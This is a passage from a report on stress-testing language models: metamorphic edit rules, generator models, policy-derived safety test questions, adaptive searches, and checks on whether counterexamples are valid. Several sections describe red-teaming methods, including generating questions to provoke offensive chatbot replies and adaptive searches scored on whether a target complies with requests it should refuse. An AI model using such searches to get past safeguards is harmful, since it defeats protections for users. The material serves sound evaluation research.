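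These variants take more work to score because there is no number to match, so a person or a judge model has to read each response. The suite must also contain plenty of answerable questions, or a target model that objected to every question would get full marks.

### LLMorph: 36 rules and 560,000 tests

In their 2025 study, Cho and colleagues tried to measure on a large scale how often such rules make a model fail. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language, and extracted the 191 relations in the catalogue. They then built 36 of these into a program, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe in detail in *LLMORPH*. Each relation has a function that edits the seed and another that compares the two outputs. Some also have a check that discards pairs the rule doesn't suit.

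One of their examples uses the rule that extra spaces should not matter. The seed gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and asked what features glaciers form. The prompt told the model to use only that sentence and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. GPT-4o wrote "unknown" for the seed and "cirque" for the version with extra spaces. LLMorph reported the mismatch as a failure. (Glaciers do in fact carve cirques, but the sentence doesn't say so, and "unknown" was the right answer under the instructions.)

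The study drew 1,000 seeds from each of four datasets, which covered reading comprehension, sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, and how two named things are related. On average, 18% of the tests failed (14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Hermes 2). The failure rate depended much more on the rule than on the model.

| Edit | Predicted result | Share of tests that failed |
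|---|---|---|
| None: the same input twice | Same | 10% |
| Change capital letters | Same | 10% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | Same | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Add keyboard mistakes | Same | 21% |
| Replace words with antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Add a negation | Different | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |
| Swap two things in a one-way relation | Opposite relation | 80% |

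In the first row, where nothing was edited, 10% of the pairs still failed because the models' outputs varied from run to run by more than the comparison allowed. Compared with that rate, adding an irrelevant sentence seems to have raised failures by about one percentage point and paraphrasing by about seven. These differences are rough, since not every rule ran on all four tasks. The 10% can't serve as a baseline for the rules that predict a different answer, because those tests fail when the answers are too similar. Many of those failures may only mean that the edit was too mild. For example, a film review that praises the acting, the script and the music is still positive after it loses one keyword.

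The 80% is hard to interpret. In these tests, the model had to name the relation between two things, such as David Bowie and "Space Oddity", and several names could be right. Cho and colleagues suspect that their scoring treated some correct answers as wrong. This is more plausible because the scoring also marked the answer to the unedited seed as wrong in about 87% of these tests. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they list this edit rule among their most effective, with few false alarms.

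The researchers read 967 failures, taking up to three from each combination of model, task and rule, and judged 38% of them to be false alarms. Because they sampled rare and common kinds of failure equally, this figure is closer to an average over the rules than to the share of all failures that were false. The rate ranged from 0% to 70% for particular rules and tasks. The most common cause was an edit that changed the seed too much or too little. For instance, a rule about misspellings produced a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs. If one answer describes Charles II as the "son" of Charles I and the other as his "successor", both are right.

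Rerunning the failures does not filter out the false ones. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times, and 28% failed on all ten runs. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 21% of the genuine ones and 23% of the false ones failed every time. Of the false failures caused by a bad edit, 46% failed every time, which makes sense because rerunning a test does not fix the edit.

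The three models tested are old now, so current models probably fail less often. The false alarms are less likely to have gone away, because their most common cause was faulty edits. Hermes 2, one of the three models, wrote the more complicated edits, so using a better model to write them might reduce the false alarms.

### Raising the severity step by step

Most of these rules make an edit of only one size, so a failure shows that the edit was enough to break the model, but not how small an edit would have been enough. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) graded the edits at five levels. The seeds were the 100 school maths problems behind GSM-Symbolic, a template-based test. A language model wrote variants in seven families, following instructions for each family and level.

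For most families, Golsefid then measured how much of the text had changed and filed each variant under the level it had actually reached, whatever level the instructions had asked for. The measure is

severity = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. For example, adding "Notebooks are £5 each." to the pens question takes it from 63 characters to 86, and the severity is 1 − 126/149, or about 0.15. Each family has its own ranges for the five levels.

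This score measures how different a variant looks, which may have little to do with how hard it is. Changing 12 pens to 18 would score less than 0.02, although it changes the answer from £8 to £12. A complete rewording scores higher than the notebook sentence, although the rewording contains nothing distracting.

Every variant also had to pass automatic validity checks. For the six families that should keep the answer, these checks confirmed that the problem's original numbers were still present. In most families, language models also judged whether the meaning was intact and whether any added material was irrelevant. For the seventh family, a judge model confirmed that the question had become unanswerable. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed. Golsefid acknowledges that the study still needs a comparison with human judgements. This gap matters because about half of the candidate failures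 in LEST were spoiled variants that had passed automatic checks.

The table gives the lowest level at which each model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited seeds. A dash means it never did.

| Family | What higher levels bring | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Looser paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Noise | More misspelling and corruption | – | – | – | 2 |
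| Format | More disruption, same words | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant facts | More distractors, harder to tell apart | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding | More text on the same topic | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | More forceful instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | A different kind of question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

More accurate models were not always more robust to edits. GPT-4o mini got 89% of the unedited seeds right and Phi-4 mini only 72%, yet GPT-4o mini fell below its threshold with even the mildest irrelevant facts, while Phi-4 mini did about as well with irrelevant facts as without them. Conflicting instructions were the only graded edit that made all four models fall below their thresholds, and the two strongest did so only at the top level.

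When Golsefid averages over all seven families, accuracy holds up fairly well through level 4 and then drops sharply at level 5. Between the unedited seeds and level 5, o4-mini falls from 98% to 65%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 94% to 46%, GPT-4o mini from 89% to 41% and Phi-4 mini from 72% to 41%. Much of the drop comes from a change in question type rather than more severe editing, because the five levels of the unanswerable family are five different kinds of question, which Golsefid numbered only for consistency. Level 1 leaves out a necessary fact, and the models noticed this 92% to 95% of the time. Level 5 rests on an impossible premise, and three of the models recognized only 7% or 8% of these questions. Otherwise, they did the arithmetic and returned a number.

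Golsefid attributes the drop at level 5 to questions with impossible premises, but this can't be right for Phi-4 mini. It recognized 47% of those premises, above its overall 41% at that level, so these questions raised its average. Its decline must come from the other families, probably including conflicting instructions. Oddly, the weakest of the four models did best on impossible premises. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the model that judged these responses was GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test.

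Testers who grade their edits should therefore plot each family separately and leave unanswerable questions out of any curve of accuracy against severity.

### When fixed rules are worth using

Fixed rules work best when the same suite must be run repeatedly. Cho and colleagues suggest running LLMorph automatically after each change to a model or its prompt and looking for a significant rise in the failure rate. False alarms matter less here because the old and new versions face the same faulty variants, so much of the error should cancel out.

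The rules also take little effort to run. LLMorph needs only two or three model calls per seed, and Zheng and colleagues note that this kind of testing can generate huge numbers of tests without manual checking. Cho and colleagues describe the faults it finds as coming "at zero human cost", but that leaves out the work of checking which failures are real. Reading their 99,099 failures at one a minute would take about 1,650 hours, most of a working year.

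With a fixed rule, the tester also knows exactly what changed. If a target handles rewording but fails whenever a second price appears, the second price is the likely trigger. Identifying the trigger is still far from fixing the fault. Terragni observes that a failing test in ordinary software points to a specific place in the code, whereas the root cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters. A developer can change the prompt or filter the outputs without finding that cause.

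The same regularity also causes the method's weaknesses. Each rule is narrow, so results on a thousand questions about packs of pens reveal little about how a model handles problems in which a shop charges by weight. Rules are also easy to train for, because anyone who has the template can generate as many practice questions as they like, and Cho and colleagues suggest feeding the failures back into training. A model trained on 10,000 pack questions may pass the suite without being any better at shop problems in general.

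Finally, fixed edit rules can produce questions that nobody would ask. To test unfamiliar wording, Racharak and colleagues asked whether it would be common "to find a penguin in Miami quickly". A model that fails on this question has a weakness, but few of its users will ever encounter it.

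## Having language models write the counterexamples

A language model can make edits that a fixed rule can't, because a rule's writers have to reduce each edit to a template or a word swap. The model can follow a looser instruction, such as "add a price that a careless reader might include", and fit the new sentence to each seed. It also makes mistakes that a template wouldn't, so the testers have to state exactly what it may change and discard any output that breaks those limits.

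### The basic pipeline

The model that writes the variants is the *generator*. For each seed, the testers send it the question and its answer, the relevant part of the guidance policy and an example or two. It returns the variant, the answer it expects and a reason why the variant might cause trouble. Here is an instruction for edit B of the pens policy, which adds an irrelevant price:

> Question: Pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack. What do 12 pens cost?
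> Answer: £8
>
> Write five new versions of this question. In each, add one sentence giving the price of something the question does not ask about. Change nothing else. The answer must stay the same.
>
> Example of an added sentence: "Notebooks are £5 each."
>
> Use a different product each time. Do not offer pens in any other way, such as singly or in a bigger pack. For each version, give the full question, the answer with your working, and one sentence on why someone might get it wrong. If you cannot write five that follow these rules, write fewer.

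Suppose the generator returns versions with these added sentences.

| Added sentence | Generator's answer | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| "Rulers are £3 each." | £8 | Keep it |
| "Rulers cost £3 each." | £8 | Drop it as a near-duplicate |
| "A gift box of three pens is £1.50." | £8 | Drop it, because 12 pens could now cost £6 |
| "Staplers are £7 each." | £15 | Check it, because the answer should be £8 |

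A program can do some of this filtering. For edit B, it can delete the added sentence and confirm that the rest matches the seed exactly. It can also drop one of any two variants that are too similar. But the gift box variant would pass both tests, so a person or a judge model has to look for problems like this. The policy already sets the expected answer at £8, so comparing it with the generator's own answer is a useful check. With the staplers, the generator seems to have made the mistake the variant was meant to test for, and the variant itself is fine.

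*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) includes a longer instruction of this type, for generating inputs that expose wrong solutions to programming-contest problems. An input succeeds only if a trusted solution handles it and the wrong one gives a different output, crashes or runs out of time. The instruction also lists kinds of input to include, such as the smallest possible case, extreme values and cases where all the values are equal. Such a list makes the generator less likely to write the same test many times.

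A suite written by a model is still preset if that model never sees the target's outputs. Testers should save the variants as well as the instruction, because rerunning the same instruction will usually produce different variants.

The best-known early use of such a pipeline had no seeds. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a large DeepMind model. Gopher was also the generator. It wrote 500,000 different questions from a one-line prompt, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

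With that many questions, the method can work even if most of them are useless. But nobody had specified what a right answer would be, so the results depended on the classifier's accuracy. Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased, and that a flawed one should only be used to pick out candidates for further checking. A flawed classifier may also miss whole types of failure, and checking the candidates would not reveal them.

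### POLARIS: from policy clauses to test questions

Another approach starts with written rules. LEST, the study of system-card claims, could not test a claim that had no seed. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this gap by generating questions from the rules. Its system, POLARIS, used 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents.

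A language model first splits each clause into single prohibitions. A ban on distributing drugs or firearms, for example, becomes two rules. The model then writes each rule in logical form:

∀x, y: P(x, y) ⇒ Violation(Rᵢ)

This means that rule Rᵢ is broken whenever x and y meet the conditions P. For the firearms rule, the conditions are that x is a user, y is a firearm and x distributes y. POLARIS collects the people, objects and actions from all the rules into one network, merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user", and adds links that a language model rates as plausible. It then takes random walks through the network. Each walk outlines a violation of one or more rules, and a generator turns the outline into a question, so testers can trace every question back to the policy.

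Lu and colleagues define clause coverage as

number of rules with at least one test question / number of rules,

and they report 100%. This is a low bar, since one question is enough to cover a rule, however many ways there are to break it. The figure also depends on the translation into logic. A judge model rated about 92% of the translations as correct, and a question built on an incorrect one could count towards a rule that it doesn't test. POLARIS does try to filter out faulty translations before it writes any questions.

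The study tested six older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On five of the six, POLARIS found more failures than any of the fixed benchmarks. According to one judge model, GPT-5-mini, it found 13,722 on Mistral-7B, compared with 2,850 for the most productive fixed benchmark. The exception was Llama-2, on which POLARIS found 832 failures and SOS-Bench found 1,034.

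Raw failure counts favour large suites. SORRY-Bench, the source of LEST's seeds, has 440 requests and so can't find more than 440 failures, while POLARIS generated 28,660 questions in one batch for about $70. Lu and colleagues defend counting by arguing that the aim is to find as many failures as possible. They matched the number of questions only when comparing POLARIS with another automatic generator, so that comparison is much better evidence for POLARIS than the one with fixed benchmarks. The other generator found 84 failures on Mistral-7B and 2,294 on Qwen-7B, where POLARIS found 11,150.

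The logic is less clearly worth the trouble. When Lu and colleagues gave the generator the policies as ordinary text, 88.9% of its questions were about something the policy prohibits, compared with 92.9% for the full system. Testers with a short policy could probably skip the logic, as long as they record which clause each question came from.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much of each existing benchmark POLARIS had reproduced, counting an old question as covered if a new one was close enough in meaning. Coverage of SOS-Bench was 9%, 54% or 95%, depending on which of three similarity cut-offs they used. Testers who use such a cut-off to remove duplicates should set its value in the policy, because it can greatly change the size of the suite.

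### How an adaptive search works

None of these methods needs the target's outputs to write the questions. An adaptive search does, and it has four parts:

- a *score* for each variant, such as the share of five runs in which the target gets it wrong;
- a *set of kept variants*, usually those with the highest scores so far;
- an *update rule* for using them to produce the next batch, for example by showing them to the generator as examples;
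- a *budget*, such as 100 variants per seed, after which the search stops even if it has found nothing.

Researchers also run searches like this against safeguards, with a score that rises when the target complies with a request it should refuse.

If the score counts only failures, the search may find one trick and repeat it. This happened when Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward their generator for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. A gentler method raised the share of offensive replies while keeping the questions about as varied as before. It put five earlier questions into each prompt as examples, choosing them at random with weights proportional to e^(10r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with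 r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1, but there were thousands of high-scoring questions to pick from.

Another remedy is to build variety into the score:

score = w − λs.

Here w is the share of runs that the target gets wrong, s is the similarity to the closest kept variant, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much variety matters. With λ = 0.5, a variant that the target gets wrong in three of five runs but that nearly copies an earlier one (s = 0.9) scores 0.15. A variant that the target gets wrong in only two runs but that is quite new (s = 0.2) scores 0.30, so the search ranks it higher.

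The score also has to exclude invalid variants, because if a question's expected answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will appear to fail. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *ATGEN*, which trained models to write tests for faulty programs. The generator had to supply an input and its expected output, and it got no reward for exposing a bug unless that output was correct. Whenever it succeeded, the system looked for another faulty program that passed its test and continued training on that one. The larger of the two models exposed the fault with a correct test 37% of the time, compared with 16% for an earlier method that trained on a fixed set of bugs.

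The number of failures found also depends on the number of attempts allowed. *CodeHacker* (2026) searches for inputs that break contest programs and counts a success if at least one input works within a set number of trials. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), models wrote tests to expose security flaws in code. GPT-5.4 exposed a flaw in 20% of the tasks when asked for one test per task, and in 40% when asked for 10 to 20 (it wrote 14.7 on average).

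If each of those tests had independently had a 20% chance of success, GPT-5.4 would have succeeded in 96% of the tasks. Evidently some tasks were much harder than others, or the extra tests repeated the earlier ones. A larger budget helped GPT-OSS-20B far less, raising its success rate from 14% to 17%, but the model wrote fewer than five tests on average even when asked for at least ten.

### ArenaBencher: searching against several models

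To avoid the unfairness of a search against one model, Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ARENABENCHER*, scored each variant on several. They used six small open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each seed, the procedure is:

1. GPT-4o describes what the question tests, such as multiplication in several steps.
2. GPT-4o writes five new questions that test the same thing, with answers.
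3. GPT-4o checks each answer and confirms that the question still tests the same thing. It discards the ones that fail.
4. Three of the six models try the remaining questions. A question's score is the models' average loss, which is higher when they do worse. The three models change from round to round, so that each of the six is used about equally often.
5. The three questions with the highest scores become examples for the next round.
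6. After three rounds, the question with the highest score replaces the seed.

The search therefore covers at most 15 candidates per seed. Liu and colleagues applied it to school maths problems, commonsense questions and harmful requests that a model should refuse. They measured difficulty as the failure rate of the best model, and separation as the average distance between the models' scores and their mean.

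| Test | Best model's failure rate, before and after | Separation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 9.9% → 41.4% | 15.2 → 12.2 |
| Commonsense questions | 31.4% → 47.0% | 8.5 → 7.2 |
| Harmful requests | 5.2% → 24.2% | 17.1 → 14.5 |

All three tests became much harder but worse at separating the models, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement. Separation and "fairness" can't both improve, because the paper defines fairness as 100 minus separation. A test that every model fails equally often would get a perfect fairness score, even though it couldn't tell the models apart.

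The new questions affected some models more than others. On school maths, Llama-3.2-3B lost 48 points and Mistral-7B lost only 13, which moved Mistral-7B from fifth place to third.

Three people checked 100 of the new maths questions and judged 96 of them valid, so invalid questions can't explain a rise of more than 30 points in the failure rate. Some of the rise may come from harder arithmetic. In one failed rewrite that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-4o added a division step and left out a fact needed for the answer. ArenaBencher was meant to address memorization, and failing because of an extra step doesn't show that a model had memorized the original question. The six models that scored the candidates also took the final test, so part of the rise could come from selecting questions they had failed by chance. Testing a few models not used in the search would have helped settle this.

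### How well do models find counterexamples?

Most of the evidence comes from computer programs, because testers can run a program and see whether it fails. In REFUTE, a benchmark from early 2025, a model receives a problem and an incorrect program and must find an input that makes the program give the wrong answer. For example, the program might fill a bag that holds 10 kg by always taking the item with the most value per kilogram. One counterexample is a 6 kg item worth £66 and two 5 kg items worth £50 each. The program takes the 6 kg item and has no room for another, so the bag holds £66 of goods instead of £100.

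*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested on REFUTE could solve about 48% of the problems themselves but found a counterexample for fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs.

Later benchmarks report much higher figures, but for different tasks. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), the best combination of model and method exposed just under 63% of a varied set of wrong programs. For *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in real Java projects and asked coding agents to write a test exposing each one. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 69% of cases, with up to three attempts at each. The weakest of the six agents scored 50 percentage points lower. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) asked models to make open-source software crash, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 60 of 77 challenges.

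Models have probably improved since REFUTE, but comparing 9% with 69% exaggerates the improvement, because Qi and colleagues told the agents what kind of bug to look for and where it was. *VIBEPASS* (2026) tested 12 leading models on 173 cases and found that the main difficulty was guessing what might be wrong with a program, rather than writing the test. The models that were best at general coding weren't necessarily the best at this.

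A guidance policy can supply part of that guess by naming a likely weakness, but it may name the wrong one. The *Secure Agentic Coding* study gave GPT-5.4 a hint about the type of flaw. The right hint didn't help, and a wrong one cut the model's success rate from 27% to 17%. It therefore seems sensible to have the generator write some variants without a hint.

Zouak and colleagues tested the same ability in mathematics. They took true theorems and removed one condition from each, which often makes the theorem false. For example, "no even number greater than 2 is prime" is true, but without "greater than 2" it is false, because 2 is prime. For each false theorem, a short program could check any proposed counterexample. Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families found a valid counterexample to between 42% and 58% of 201 false theorems on the first try. These rates may be somewhat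 inflated, because the test included only theorems for which Gemini 3.1 Pro had already found a counterexample that passed the check.

Training a model to find counterexamples can also make it worse at recognizing true theorems. Zouak and colleagues showed 347 true theorems to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and it recognized 27% of them as true. After they trained it to imitate counterexamples, it recognized none and would invent counterexamples to true theorems. Reinforcement learning then raised the share it recognized to 65% when the reward depended only on whether the example contradicted the theorem's conclusion, and to 34% when the reward also gave partial credit for meeting the theorem's conditions.

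They blame the partial credit, but the same reward's penalty for answering that there was no counterexample may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, testers who train a generator should include cases where the right response is to return nothing.

These results don't carry over directly to testing language models. A generator can read a faulty program line by line, but it can't inspect another model for weaknesses in the same way. On the other hand, a contest program may fail on only one rare type of input, while a language model may have many unrelated weaknesses, and a counterexample needs to expose only one of them.

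### Blind spots shared by generator and target

If the generator and the target learned from similar text, they may have similar weaknesses. The generator may then fail to produce questions that the target would get wrong, or it may get the answer wrong in the same way. Suppose the generator writes a variant in which every fourth pack of pens is free, but fails to apply the new rule and gives the expected answer as £8. If the target also fails to apply the rule, it answers £8 and the suite records a pass. The pens policy prevents this by taking the expected answer from a formula. For seeds without a formula, the answer should come from a person or from a model unrelated to the generator and the target.

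There is some evidence that different language models write similar tests. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 software tests written by four language models. The tests concentrated on normal inputs and expected behaviour, and often missed unusual values and error conditions. This happened even for simple functions, so code complexity can't be the whole explanation. Human testers have the same habit, and the models may have learned it from them.

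Using several generators helps only if they miss different things. If two generators each find 60 out of 100 kinds of failure, independently of one another, together they will find 84. If they find the same 60, the second adds nothing. The results in *FuzzingBrain-Bench* are close to this second case. The best model succeeded in 60 of the 77 challenges and every model failed in 13, so all the others together added only four. (They may have found different bugs in the challenges that the best model had also solved.)

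Swapping the generator can also change the results in ways that are hard to interpret. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for failures, found higher error rates and more groups of related failures when Llama-3.3-70B wrote the questions than when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The general pattern across the target models stayed the same, and *ProbeLLM* concludes that its method is robust to the choice of generator. But Llama may have written more questions with wrong reference answers. Testers comparing generators should therefore count confirmed counterexamples.

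Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models look for different failures and that testers should use both. Of the questions that paid human testers had written to provoke chatbots, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the questions from Perez and colleagues' simplest generator and at most 19% from their trained ones. *PROBE* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents find different bugs from those software maintainers fix.

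The generator's instructions can also include human work. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), a generator that could draw on people's correct and incorrect solutions to a problem had a detection rate nearly 10% higher than that of existing methods. For the pens question, the equivalent would be showing the generator wrong answers from real customers or pupils, along with their working.

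Recording which generator wrote each variant takes almost no effort. If GPT-5.5 is the target and it fails 4% of the valid variants written by another GPT model but 12% of those written by Claude, the GPT generator may share GPT-5.5's blind spots. Testers can check by giving both sets to a model from a third family. If that model also fails Claude's variants at three times the rate, Claude's variants are probably just harder.

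## Checking that the counterexamples are valid

Any of four errors unrelated to the target's ability can cause a candidate failure, and testers have to rule them all out before confirming the counterexample. The table shows how each error could arise with the pens question, whose right answer is £8.

| Error | Example | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| The seed was already flawed | The original test's answer key says £6. | Solve the seeds again without looking at the key. |
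| The edit changed the meaning or left it unclear | The reworded question says that pens "cost £2 and come in packs of three", so 12 pens could cost £8 or £24. | Have people answer the variant without seeing the seed or the expected answer. |
| The expected answer is wrong | Every fourth pack is now free, but the suite still expects £8. | Compute the answer with a program, or have two people solve the variant separately. |
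| The scorer misread the output | The target writes "£8, not counting the notebooks at £5", and the scoring program takes the last number. | Read the full output. |

Testers can check the seeds, edits and expected answers before they run the target model, but they can only check for misread outputs afterwards. These errors are common. Only 19 of LEST's 312 candidates passed checking, and Cho and colleagues rejected 38% of the failures they read.

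### Flawed seeds

Even a carefully screened test set can contain many bad items. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests that check whether a model's fix works. Three experts reviewed every problem before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

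The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a hidden test that required details the description never mentioned. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the roughly 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the set.

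OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Software agents investigated these, and a researcher then made the final decisions, counting 200 as broken (27.4% of the full set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks.

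The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks whose tests were too weak, so that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 25% and 23%, closer to the post's range.

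A flawed seed usually hides a real effect. If the answer key is wrong, a good target fails both the seed and its variants, so the pair shows no drop. But a target can also pass a flawed seed for a bad reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If a tester renamed the parameter in the hidden tests, the model would probably fail. The failure would suggest that the model had relied on memory, but it wouldn't show that the model is bad at fixing software, because nobody could guess the new name.

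Checking the seeds first saves work, because one bad seed can make all its variants invalid. The checkers should reach their own view before they see anyone else's. OpenAI's engineers judged each SWE-Bench Pro task from its description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis.

### Edits that change the meaning

Automatic edits can produce many invalid counterexamples. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 methods of altering text to GLUE, a collection of language tests, to fool the small models of the time. They report that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or also misled people.

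Their breakdown doesn't support that figure. For the methods that alter individual words, they had dropped 41% to 64% of the examples, depending on the task, because the edits fooled one model but not two others. Such edits may still be valid. They dropped another 16% to 39% for changing too many words. Human checkers therefore saw only 15% to 23% of the examples and rejected 54% to 71% of those as unusable, which is still a high rate.

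The human check was well designed. Five crowd workers labelled each variant, and it was kept only if at least four of them chose the seed's label. To qualify, workers had to get at least 85% of a practice batch right.

This kind of check also rejects some valid items. When qualified workers labelled 100 unedited examples from each task, the majority label was wrong for 5% to 15% of them, so some of the variants they rejected were probably valid. Testers can measure this error by mixing unedited seeds in with the variants. If people reject 10% of the seeds and 60% of the variants, the edits caused most of the rejections.

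Some doubtful variants also got through. In one, the seed asks which strangers have most "influenced" your life, and the edit changes "influenced" to "infected". The benchmark still labels the edited question as equivalent to one about influence, although a model could reasonably judge that their meanings differ.

Another approach is to make the edit in a form that prevents accidental changes of meaning. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing logical reasoning, keeps each seed both in English and as a logical formula. It applies a law of logic to the formula, for example turning "if A, then B" into "either not A, or B", and a language model translates the result back into English. Only the translation needs checking. The drawback is that some of the English is very odd, such as "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one."

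### What invalid variants do to the result

Suppose a suite has 400 variants, and 40 of them are invalid because their expected answers are wrong. The target model gets 90% of the seeds right for both the valid and the invalid variants.

| Variants | Number | Right on the seeds | Marked right on the variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 360 | 324 (90%) | 288 (80%) | 10 points |
| Invalid | 40 | 36 (90%) | 4 (10%) | 80 points |
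| All | 400 | 360 (90%) | 292 (73%) | 17 points |

The true drop is 10 points, but the suite shows 17. In general, if a share *v* of the variants is invalid,

apparent drop = (1 − *v*) × drop on valid variants + *v* × drop on invalid variants.

The apparent drop here is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17. The tenth of the variants with wrong answer keys account for nearly half of it, because a competent target model almost never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

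If testers find invalid variants after the run, they can remove them and recompute the results without running the target again. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) did this in a study of omissions in summaries. In each of its 80 matched pairs of summaries, one contained a fact from the source document and the other omitted it. The method changes that fact in the source and measures how far this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall further if the summary contains the fact.

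An automatic audit flagged 12 of the 80 pairs for construction defects. In some, the replacement had been made inside a longer word. In others, the edit had changed only one of the document's two statements of the fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues removed the 12 pairs and recomputed their results from the stored scores. They measured the probability that the method ranks a summary with an omission as more suspect than one without, where 0.5 is random guessing. This probability fell from 0.825 to 0.821 with the language model Falcon-7B and changed by at most 0.015 with the other three models.

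Removing 15% of the pairs made almost no difference here, although 10% badly distorted the invented example. This is probably because these defects mostly weakened the edit, whereas a wrong answer key turns right answers into failures. Testers can't tell in advance which kind of defect they have, so they should report results both with and without the invalid variants.

The audit also found 16 other cases that needed human review, and Karkehabadi and colleagues say that the remaining 68 pairs are not fully validated. A program can detect a replacement inside a word but is much worse at judging meaning. One edit in the benchmark replaced "the internet" with "the web", which barely changes the fact.

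Repairing a variant can also introduce errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, added wrong options written by language models to make guessing less effective. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these options were implausible and others were correct, which left questions with more than one right answer. Repaired variants should therefore go through the same checks again.

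### Wrong expected answers

The best check for arithmetic is a second program that calculates the answer in a different way. For the free fourth pack, the program could go through the packs one at a time, adding £2 for each unless its number is a multiple of four. If its total matches the result of the pens policy's formula for every number of packs from 1 to 100, the arithmetic is almost certainly right. The program and the formula could still be based on the same misreading of the offer, so it helps if different people write them.

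For questions that no program can solve, testers can have two people solve each one independently, as in the pens policy, and hide the expected answer from them too. If both give the same answer and it differs from the expected one, the expected answer is probably wrong. If they disagree, the question may be ambiguous or one of them may have made a mistake, so a third person should look at it.

Testers then usually report how often the two checkers agreed, but a raw percentage can mislead when flaws are rare. In *BenchBench* (2026), a study of tests written by language models, two raters looked for fatal flaws in 146 questions and agreed on 97.3% of them. But the raters flagged only five questions between them, and both flagged just one of those five.

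A better measure subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Nearly all the questions were sound, so two raters who flagged questions at random, as rarely as these two did, would agree about 96% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is (0.973 − 0.960) / (1 − 0.960), or about 0.32, which is poor. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few flaws. It is clearer to report that both raters flagged one question and that only one rater flagged each of four others.

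Language models can help find flawed questions, but they have the same problem with rare flaws. Balepur and colleagues compared 23 models with human labels on 19 kinds of writing error, such as unclear wording or more than one correct option. On exam questions written for students, GPT-5 matched the human label 87% of the time, while a program that called every question sound would have matched 93%. GPT-5 beat that program on questions from language benchmarks, 81% to 74%. A model at this level can suggest which variants people should read first, but it shouldn't make the final decision.

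### Misread outputs

Scoring errors are easy to miss because the final percentages look normal. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found several in their own tests of two small models. On one benchmark, their program could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's outputs, and it counted the other 56% as wrong. An edit that only changed how the model phrased its answers could then appear to change its accuracy.

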